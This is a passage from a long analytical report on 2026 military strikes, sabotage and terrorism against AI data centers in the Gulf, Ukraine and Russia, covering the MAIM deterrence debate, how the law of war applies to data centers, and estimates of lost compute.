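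Replacing AI chips is easiest in the Gulf. The Trump administration has given the UAE the same access to advanced American chips that European countries have, so Amazon's main obstacles there are the wait for equipment and the danger of another attack. Ukraine is under no chip sanctions, and its damaged sites needed mostly ordinary servers and network equipment. Russia has to buy advanced chips through intermediaries, at high prices, from sellers willing to risk sanctions. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September, before any of these strikes, that the difficulty of buying modern chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged in AI.

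Yandex restored its services faster than Amazon reopened its buildings. Most of the affected Russian services were running again by November 11, about a month after the strikes, while Amazon's sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline six months after they were hit. Yandex had to restore service inside Russia, whereas Amazon could move its customers elsewhere and leave the damaged sites for later, so the difference doesn't show that Yandex is better at repairs. Yandex's buildings may also take many months to repair.

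### How far did the strikes set Russian AI back?

On October 22 the Associated Press quoted Mikhail Klimarev, head of a Russian internet freedom group, as saying that the attacks had set Russia "far behind in the AI race." There was good reason to think so at the time, because the two Yandex sites that stopped completely housed all three of the supercomputers the company uses to train AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo and Galushkin was at Vladimir, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026).

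Four days later Yandex said that none of the three supercomputers was damaged. It had moved them out and was setting them up at new sites, where they would resume training language models, as reported in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently, so they don't have to be in the same place. That makes new sites easier to find.

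Yandex has every reason to reassure its customers and investors, and no outsider has confirmed its statement. Still, the statement is quite specific, and Yandex would be embarrassed if the machines never came back. If it is true, the A100 chips that Russia would struggle to replace still exist, and Yandex has lost only time on the machines. When it made the statement, the machines at Sasovo had been out of use for at least 18 days and the one at Vladimir for 15. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they still had to be brought back online.

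How much a delay matters depends on how far behind Russia already was, and estimates differ widely. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex are up to nine months behind the leading American and Chinese developers, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is up to three to five years behind. Suppose Yandex loses three months of training because of the move. The gap would grow by a third, to about a year, on Sberbank's estimate, but the change would hardly be noticeable on the university's. Sberbank is judging its own products, so its estimate is probably too low.

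The age of the equipment also suggests that Russia was well behind before October. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. Chervonenkis was the 19th most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to 101st, without any help from drones. (That list leaves out many of the largest AI clusters, whose owners don't submit them, so the true fall is probably greater.)

The return of everyday services is weak evidence that AI research has recovered. A taxi app can run on ordinary servers, so it can come back before the training machines are running again. Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, and several chatbots were among the services with lasting disruptions in late October, but these run finished models, so their return wouldn't show that training had resumed either.

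Balakovo could be the larger loss for AI. Russian state media reported in 2024 that it would house the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start operating in 2027. Sberbank hasn't said whether any of that machine was in the building. If it was, replacing the chips could take a long time. If only the building was damaged, Sberbank might install the machine elsewhere, perhaps in Moscow, where it runs Christofari Neo, its most advanced supercomputer.

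On the evidence so far, the strikes delayed Russian AI by weeks or months and made new projects riskier and more expensive. Russia was already far behind, mainly because of its shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have very little effect on the global AI race, and nothing that has come out since contradicts that forecast.

### The threat in December 2026

Kommersant estimates that the Yandex repairs will last until about April 2027, which would put them only a third of the way through in December. Yandex has opened new availability zones at secret locations. Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power grid as winter approached. Data centers there can lose power without being hit, and long blackouts leave them dependent on generators and fuel deliveries.

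In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers in the Gulf and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran had already threatened the planned Abu Dhabi complex by name. The October warning may be partly meant to deter investors, but after the March strikes cloud companies cannot dismiss it as a bluff.

An attack on cables could make it harder to recover from the loss of a data center. Amazon's Gulf customers needed working cables to copy their surviving data to other regions. If Iran damaged the cables first, customers without copies abroad might be unable to move their data out of an intact building before the next strike.

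## Why would a state attack data centers, and does the law of war protect them?

States at war attack data centers to weaken the computing that an enemy's armed forces use, to damage the enemy's economy, or both. Some strategists expect that states will in future also attack them to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. One strike can serve several purposes. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes this point about Iran's attacks on Amazon.

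### Weakening an enemy's military computing

According to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), modern armed forces collect more sensor data than their own servers can process, so they rent capacity from cloud companies. Some of that capacity runs AI. In the war with Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped the United States find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*).

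Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the March strikes on Amazon's data centers and gave a military reason for them. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That explanation is odd, because bombing a data center is a poor way to find out who was using it. Nearly three weeks later, The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the sites had any military use and unknown whether the strikes had hindered any armed forces.

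Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, gives reasons both to doubt Iran's claim and to take it seriously. US rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military property unless an official approves an exception. But Amazon is one of four companies in the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and AI systems respond faster when they run close to the fighting. If US forces used the Gulf sites, they more likely ran AI there than stored data. Using commercial servers in a third country also has a precedent. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. Iran's claim is therefore plausible in general but unproven for these buildings.

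Russia's defense ministry was more specific, saying that Datagroup's data center in Kyiv processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). Two days later, the ministry said that sites belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar had given Ukrainian forces high-speed internet, and that the strikes had forced soldiers into a "digital detox," according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Some of this is probably true in a weak sense, since large internet providers in a country at war are likely to carry some military traffic. It is less clear that the strikes did much military harm. A Ukrainian official said there was no sign of it, and Datagroup kept its services running.

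Moffet and Travers report that the United States and Israel also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, but found too little public information to judge the motive for the strikes or their legality.

### Economic pain and retaliation

On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 technology companies, 16 American and two based in the UAE, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”* (2026). The Guards again gave a military reason, calling American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets," as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

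But the same announcement reads more like a threat of punishment. "For every assassination, an American company will be destroyed," the Guards said, according to Quartz. The list included Apple, HP and Dell, which are better known for phones and office computers than for military clouds. It left out Amazon, one of the Pentagon's four main cloud suppliers. If the Guards were trying to cripple US military computing, they would hardly have left Amazon out unless they thought they had already dealt with it.

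The March strikes caused widespread disruption to banking in the UAE, as Georgia Tech notes. Anyone attacking a large commercial cloud site could expect such disruption, though that doesn't prove Iran intended it. The Gulf states had also staked much of their economic future on AI, so a few drone strikes could frighten investors as well as interrupt payments.

Ukraine publicly described the strikes as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," President Zelenskyy said on the day of the first Yandex strike (Hyatt 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, he told the British newspaper The Sun later that month that Ukraine's strikes had hurt Russia more than Russia's had hurt Ukraine, because Russia's systems are so centralized. He was measuring success by the harm caused, as a government might if it wanted to make the other side stop.

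### Stopping a rival's bid for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* described the remaining motive in March 2025. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and offered it both as a prediction of what states will do and as a policy states should adopt.

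A state might attack a rival's data centers because it fears the rival will build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that had the only one might quickly develop weapons that no one could resist, perhaps even weapons that disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its allies would be in danger too. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise of peaceful use. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of AI deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore expect powerful states to threaten sabotage rather than wait.

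They also think sabotage is feasible. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money that it would rather use to get ahead.

A state worried about a rival's AI project would first spy on it, then covertly degrade its training runs, then attack it openly over computer networks. Physical attacks on data centers, such as missile strikes, would be a last resort. With each step, the state would warn its rival that worse could follow.

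If all this is right, a government has little to gain from racing, because its project would fail before it brought any benefit. It would do better to negotiate limits and let others check that it keeps to them. Nuclear deterrence threatens terrible punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM only has to disable the dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

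### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt almost every step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the theory requires. Satellite photos can show the cooling equipment on a data center's roof, but not whether the chips below are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that states could agree to inspections and to checks on where chips are. These measures are a reasonable answer for states that have agreed to cooperate, but they don't help much with a rival that refuses.

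Even a state with good intelligence would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that a vague threat can still deter, since the United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, and no one has tested that limit. But AI companies will probably automate their research gradually, so rivals could disagree for months about whether a recursion had begun.

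Dispersed compute is a problem for the attacker too. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organization RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's figures on how widely compute is spread support this.

However, an attacker could interrupt a country's leading project by hitting the one site where the project was training its model. The interruption might be short, because a government that thought the project vital could order other users off the chips at another large site and resume training there. Delaying a determined country by a year would therefore be much harder than stopping one training run.

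The most serious objection is the risk of a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative, so China might decide it was safer to let the United States win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make things worse, because if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

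Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than a sudden attack by a frightened government. They may be right that an open race would also be dangerous, but this doesn't show that an explicit threat to attack would make it less dangerous.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even then the threat of sabotage would force the country to spend on defenses and might push it toward safer methods. This is the more modest claim that the threat would slow a race rather than prevent one.

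Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the theory, with China as the worried rival. The estimates are a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then respond with attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney gives this 25% as the chance that the theory's dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second step already requires China's attacks to have delayed American AI by that long, so the same numbers imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay and a 25% chance that the United States also gives way. All three inputs are one analyst's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the final figure to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%.

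Mazarr, of RAND, instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, hide and defend its own to make them harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, call for more resilient AI infrastructure to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The disagreement also affects ordinary security decisions, because other states may think a company that protects its buildings against terrorists is preparing for an AI race.

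### Have the strikes of 2026 tested the theory?

The attacks confirm that data centers are vulnerable. They also weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that governments regard missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable, because several governments have now carried out attacks on them openly. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) already treats Iran's strikes as an example of how a state could degrade a rival's AI, though its model is a qualitative sketch with no estimate of how well this would work.

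But none of the strikes was meant to stop an attempt to build superintelligence. Ukraine's attack on Balakovo, the planned site of Russia's biggest supercomputer, comes closest, but Russia was far behind in AI and Ukraine had more immediate reasons to attack.

The strikes are also weak evidence about escalation. Ukraine hit data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years. A Chinese attack on a data center in Texas might start a war. Delaney notes that such an attack would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

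Ukraine may not have been targeting Yandex's supercomputers, which the company says survived. Still, an attacker trying to stop a rival's AI project would need to do more than delay it by weeks or months.

### What counts as a lawful target

The law of war divides objects into civilian objects, which no one may attack, and military objectives. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same definition binds them as customary law. A data center is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

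- Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action."
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a data center is a military objective usually depends on its current use and its purpose, which means its future use. Just Security's analysis contrasts a site that processes military intelligence, which clearly contributes to military action, with one that holds personnel files on park rangers, which doesn't. The particular building has to do military work, or be almost certain to do it in future, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. Because each building needs its own assessment, the Revolutionary Guards' declaration that 18 companies were military objectives has no legal effect.

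Revenge doesn't justify an attack either. The treaty that defines military objectives also bans reprisals against civilian objects, and it binds both Russia and Ukraine, as another Just Security article explains. Ukraine therefore needs a military reason to strike Yandex, just as Russia needs one to strike Kyiv's internet providers. A strike on a military objective isn't unlawful merely because the attacker also wanted revenge. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications on both sides.

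A strike under MAIM would have trouble meeting this test. According to Just Security's analysis, a data center isn't a target merely because someone once trained a military AI model there. If a rival's training site had no military users, the attacker would have to argue that it was almost certain to have them later, and fear of a future superintelligence seems to fall well short of that. In peacetime the attacker would also have to justify using force at all, which the UN Charter generally forbids except in self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defense.

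Even when a site is a military objective, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. The precautions rule also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce that harm.

### Was Iran's strike on Amazon in the UAE lawful?

On the public evidence, the strike on Amazon's UAE sites does not meet the first condition, because no one has shown that any armed force used them. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian, and must resolve the doubt before attacking. If the Guards struck the sites to find out what they were for, that alone would make the attack unlawful.

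Legal scholars differ on how firmly to condemn the Iranian attacks. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis concludes that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no present or near-certain military use, but leaves open whether they did. The more cautious view seems better, because armies don't usually disclose which servers they rent. Still, Iran needed good information before launching the drones, and it had published none when these analyses appeared.

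Amazon's damaged data center in Bahrain is a separate case because a drone reportedly struck nearby, and it isn't clear whether Iran was aiming at the building. If Iran was attacking something else, the damage would count as incidental harm.

If US forces were using the UAE sites to run AI for operations against Iran, the sites would make an effective contribution, and disabling them would probably bring a definite advantage. Backups elsewhere wouldn't change this, according to Just Security's analysis and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute. But Just Security's analysis adds that backups make the advantage smaller, so it would take less civilian harm to make the attack disproportionate.

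The civilian harm that an attacker must consider depends on which view of the law one accepts. The United States and Israel hold that if the military part of a building can't be attacked separately, the whole building is a military objective, including the parts that civilians use. Under this view, Iran could ignore the destruction of banks' and shops' servers in the same building and would have to consider only harm to people and to other property nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must also weigh the damage to civilian servers and try to limit it. On the facts assumed here, the case against the strike is therefore stronger under the ICRC's view.

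Some of the worst losses might not count on either view. Amazon's customers permanently lost data, but lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects. Trouble reaching a bank account is an inconvenience, which doesn't count unless it leads to something worse, such as severe hunger. Patient deaths caused by a hospital losing its records would count, but only if the attacker could have foreseen them. Attackers often couldn't, because cloud companies seldom reveal which services run in which building.

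### Why shared buildings are hard to protect

A cloud site can serve an army, a hospital and a food delivery company at once, and their data may sit on the same machines, so a drone strike can't hit only the army's share. Moffet and Travers argue that a physical attack on such a site could be indiscriminate, and so unlawful, even if the military use were real. On the more common reading, sufficient military use makes the whole building a target, and civilian users are protected only by the rules on proportionality and precautions. The rule on precautions might require the attacker to use a cyberattack on the military servers instead of a bomb, if it can.

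SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centers should not be lawful targets. Under the present rules, only those that do no significant military work are protected from direct attack.

Shared clouds can also spread a war to neutral countries. UNIDIR warns that an army's data and software may be hosted in such countries, which gives its enemy a reason to attack there. Just Security's analysis concludes that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began a new armed conflict with each country. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that cyber and physical attacks on data centers and undersea cables become more likely in wartime.

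Defending governments must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attack. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once war begins. Moffet and Travers say states should keep military and civilian data centers physically apart, just as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. South Korea has a separate defense data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon also makes self-contained modules that the US military can operate at a distance from civilian sites.

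Where separation isn't feasible, Just Security's analysis suggests that armed forces could at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking data. But separate facilities may not match what the big cloud companies offer. Israel argues that its own government data centers couldn't provide the advanced chips and storage it gets from those companies.

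## How serious is the threat from terrorism and state-sponsored sabotage?

Terrorists and saboteurs have done much less damage to AI infrastructure than armies did in 2026. Neither group is publicly known to have put a large AI data center out of action. They have had more success against power lines and communications equipment, which are harder to guard. The attackers include people hired by states, state-backed armed groups, and domestic extremists, a few of whom oppose AI itself.

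### Hired proxies and the Starlink fires

On October 18, 2026, arsonists started a fire on the grounds of the Delska data center in Vilnius, Lithuania. A security guard quickly put it out and the equipment kept working, according to Daily Baltic's *Two men suspected of terrorism over Starlink arson attempts* (2026). Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius called the attempt an obvious part of Russia's "hybrid war," a term for sabotage and other hostile acts short of open fighting. But investigators had not yet established the full circumstances, according to The Insider's *Lithuania reports attempted arson attack on Starlink equipment* (2026).

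The target was probably the Starlink equipment at the site rather than the data center itself. SpaceX rents part of the site for nine antennas that serve Starlink, its satellite internet network, which Ukraine's army uses. Arsonists had already set fire to Starlink stations near Warsaw on September 23 and near Sofia in October. Lithuanian officials suspect the same two men of the Vilnius and Sofia attacks and say other members of the same group carried out the one near Warsaw.

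The attempted arson is better evidence that someone can send arsonists to a data center than that anyone wants to destroy one. CEOBS goes too far in taking it as a sign that data centers have become targets in hybrid warfare, because it also considers Starlink the more likely target. If SpaceX had put its antennas beside a warehouse, the arsonists would presumably have gone there instead.

Accounts of the damage in Poland and Bulgaria conflict. Kommersant's *Германия выдаст Польше подозреваемых в поджоге станции Starlink* (2026) describes the Polish station as destroyed, while The Insider reports that the fire failed to disable it. A Bulgarian member of parliament counted 11 burned antennas out of 17, but Abendzeitung's *Zwei Deutsche nach Starlink-Anschlag in Auslieferungshaft* (2026) gives eight. The head of Lithuania's crisis center said in Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted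 arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026) that a successful attack there would probably have caused some disruption, but that other stations were available.

On October 27 Lithuania formally named the two men as suspects, on allegations that include committing a terrorist act. Both live in Germany and are in custody there, and neither has any known connection to Lithuania. Bulgaria wants Germany to extradite them, and their lawyers plan to fight the request, according to *Germany holds two 19-year-olds over Bulgaria's Starlink arson* (Zoria, 2026). At the end of October Lithuania had not decided whether to make its own request. In the Polish case, a Stuttgart court has ruled that Germany may extradite two Turkish citizens to Poland, according to a November 30 report, *Германия одобрила выдачу Польше подозреваемых в поджоге объектов Starlink* (Charter 97, 2026). No court has yet convicted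 any of the four.

Polish authorities believe the Turkish suspects worked for Russian intelligence. The German magazine Der Spiegel links them to a Turkish criminal gang, the Daltons. Hiring criminals is cheap for a government and easy to deny, but police identified suspects in all three countries within three weeks.

### Were the Baltic cable cuts sabotage?

Intent is harder to prove at sea. European governments have blamed Russia and its proxies for damage to undersea cables, but the evidence has not supported some of these suspicions.

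On December 25, 2024, the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and broke one power cable and four data cables. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who said it was an accident. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case. It found that prosecutors had not proved intent, and that any negligence was a matter for the country where the ship was registered or the crew's home countries. In January 2025 Swedish authorities seized another ship, the Vezhen, after damage to a cable between Sweden and Latvia. About a week later the prosecutor ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

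These decisions don't rule out Russian involvement in the other cuts. But the cable industry repairs 150 to 200 faults worldwide in an ordinary year, and fishing boats and anchors cause most of them, so a broken cable is weak evidence of sabotage even in a tense region.

The Finnish power cable was out of service for nearly six months. The broken data cables caused much less trouble, because traffic could take other routes. A data center on a well-connected coast should therefore have slower connections at worst if one or two data cables are cut. The Gulf has fewer routes, which makes Iran's threat to the cables there more serious.

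### Armed groups with a state behind them

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and receives weapons from Iran, have attacked ships and oil plants. In February 2024 they hit the cargo ship Rubymar in the Red Sea. The crew abandoned the ship, and its trailing anchor probably cut three data cables between Europe and Asia. The Houthis denied targeting the cables, and their denial is believable because the ship drifted for days before it sank.

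The Houthis could do much more harm on purpose. In January 2022 their drones and missiles reached Abu Dhabi and killed three people at an oil depot. The huge AI complex the UAE has planned there would also be within range. Such an attack would resemble Iran's strikes on Amazon in March much more than the fire in Vilnius, and the group might be able to repeat it. This assessment is based on the group's capability, as there is no known Houthi attack on a data center.

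### Domestic extremists

In the best-documented plot against a data center, a Texan named Seth Pendley planned in 2021 to blow up an Amazon facility in Virginia that he believed served the FBI and the CIA. The plot had nothing to do with AI. He hoped to provoke the government into a reaction that would turn Americans against it. An undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*).

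Pendley thought the attack could "kill off about 70% of the internet." His estimate was far too high, because Amazon alone has data centers in dozens of regions. But such an attack could still kill people working in the building.

Opposition to AI has since become a motive. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, near Paris. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. This is the known case closest to terrorism against AI computing. Arson at a building site can delay new capacity, but few of the expensive chips are likely to be there yet.

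Other attackers have targeted people. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported that on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Four days later, a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect reportedly carried a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI. *Beyond Misuse* cautioned that no court had yet established the allegations in these cases.

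Neither attack damaged any chips, but attacks on officials could still slow the growth of compute if councils became afraid to approve new sites. In the Miami Herald, the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage describes a "substitution effect," in which violence moves to easier targets as companies protect their executives and offices. Local politicians are easier targets because they have no guards and their home addresses are public.

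### Attacks on the power supply

Power lines are easier targets than data centers. A data center can have fences and guards, but the lines that feed it may run for many kilometers across open country. Lubrano describes several attacks in Europe that cut power to whole districts.

| Date | Place | Reported effect | Claimed or apparent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Grenoble, France | Thousands of people and hundreds of businesses lost power | Two companies that make chips and electronic components |
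| 2024 | Grünheide, near Berlin | Tesla's factory stopped for several days | Tesla |
| May 2025 | Cannes, France | About 160,000 homes affected | The film festival and local technology factories |
| September 2025 | Berlin | Tens of thousands of households lost power, some for days | Adlershof technology park |
| January 2026 | Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The fossil fuel industry and AI's demand for electricity |

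An attack in January cut power to households in Berlin, and the last of them got it back about four days later. A group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and cited AI data centers, which Lubrano calls "power-thirsty," among its reasons. The outage mostly left ordinary residents in the cold, and Lubrano reports no harm to any data center.

A data center with full backup can run through a four-day power cut if fuel deliveries keep arriving, but large AI sites with too few generators would have to stop training or turn away users. Fabs are more sensitive because a sudden loss of power can ruin the wafers in production, so the Grenoble attack is also relevant to the supply of new chips.

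Tesla estimated its loss at several hundred million euros. This may be too high, since Tesla was assessing its own damage, but it shows roughly how much one attack on a power supply can cost a single large customer.

### How much could saboteurs destroy?

The damage depends far more on whether equipment burns than on whether it loses power. Colossus 2 has roughly 4% of the world's AI compute. If it lost power for four days, the world would lose about 0.04% of a year's computing:

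0.04 × 4 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0004

If a fire destroyed the whole site and the owner took 18 months to rebuild it, the loss would be 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06, or 6% of a year's computing, about 137 times the loss from the shorter outage. Both figures leave out the growth of compute elsewhere, which would make the long outage matter less. Arsonists would be very unlikely to burn down a site of that size, and a fire in one hall would cause a much smaller loss.

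Small countries have less spare capacity to fall back on if a data center is attacked. In 2025 protesters in Nepal set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group. It was not an AI data center, and the fire was part of a mass uprising, but a determined group of arsonists might have had the same effect.

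Saboteurs sometimes hit several places at once. Anarchists disrupted several high-speed rail lines during the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, affecting about 800,000 passengers. In April 2026, around the French city of Bourges, others attacked several electrical facilities that supply arms factories. A coordinated attack could likewise target the grid connections of several data centers, which would defeat a backup plan that assumes only one site loses power.

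Armies remain a greater danger than terrorists or saboteurs because they can destroy well-guarded buildings and attack again the next day. Ukraine hit three large Yandex sites in four days, while arsonists took 25 days to attack three Starlink stations, and at least one of those attacks failed completely. Saboteurs also risk arrest each time they act, while a drone's operator can be hundreds of kilometers away.

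The comparison changes if a government uses sabotage to prepare for war, for instance by damaging power lines or cables just before a missile attack. Nobody has publicly documented such a combined attack on data centers.

### Why it matters who did it

A government that wants to deter sabotage by threatening punishment has to know who was responsible and convince its allies, who may share the consequences of any response. Sinkevičius blamed Russia within hours of the Vilnius fire, but Lithuania took nine days to name suspects. In the Polish case, 68 days passed between the fire and the news of a ruling on extradition, and the trial is still to come. Even a conviction might not establish who paid for the arson.

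An armed group can also shield its sponsor. When drones and missiles halted about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production in September 2019, the Houthis claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied any part, but neither country launched a military strike on Iran in response. Doubt about who was responsible may have been one reason, but both also wanted to avoid a war.

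Publishing intelligence can make an accusation more convincing, but it may expose the source. Governments can still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or arrest proxies on weaker evidence than a court would need. These responses give states a reason to avoid sabotage, although a state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from further ones.

Attribution also affects who pays for the damage. Property policies commonly exclude war, and many exclude terrorism, which owners can insure against separately. A fire might be covered by a property policy if vandals set it, be covered only by a terrorism policy if anarchists did, or lead to years of litigation if a foreign government paid for it. The drug company Merck had such a dispute after the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, which the United States attributed to Russia's military. Merck's insurers invoked an exclusion for warlike acts, but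 New Jersey courts ruled against them. Insurers have since tightened their wording on cyberattacks, so future victims may not get the same result.

### Official warnings and their critics

American security agencies have begun to track "anti-tech extremism." An intelligence-sharing center in Western Pennsylvania warned that states, criminals and extremists "may target U.S. data centers," according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. A Virginia bulletin said anti-government extremists might scout technology sites, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. The Soufan Center (2026) found that sabotage of data centers was the most common physical threat made in the online discussions it surveyed.

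Europol's counts of attacks and plots are better evidence of the threat than warnings or angry posts. A warning that someone "may" attack can't turn out to be wrong, and almost none of the people who write angry posts go on to commit arson. According to Lubrano, who cites Europol's figures, left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024, and 36% in 2025, including failed and foiled attacks. These shares show no steady rise and cover all left-wing and anarchist causes. Most of the attacks damaged property without hurting anyone.

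Critics think the American label is too broad. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told the Miami Herald that intelligence reports have long treated protest as a first step toward violence. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, describe a document that shows police searching social media for posts against AI data centers. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, takes the threat more seriously but agrees that much of the opposition to data centers is peaceful and that repressing it could drive some people toward extremism.

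The critics are right about the surveillance, and Lubrano is probably right that attacks will continue, but owners can't use either point to estimate the probability of an attack. Nobody has compiled a full database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases often file them under other causes. They often list even the Unabomber, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology, as an environmentalist.

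Even a perfect database would contain very few attacks on AI data centers, so any estimate of their rate would be very uncertain. If it recorded exactly one attack in the past year, and attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.025 a year (one every 40 years) to 5.6 a year.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. The three Starlink fires in 25 days equal a rate of more than 40 a year, but the same group apparently set all of them, and the arrests may have ended the series. State-sponsored sabotage is especially hard to forecast from past cases because it depends on a few officials, who can order a campaign after years without one or call one off within days.

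## What would a war over Taiwan or Korea do to the supply of AI chips?

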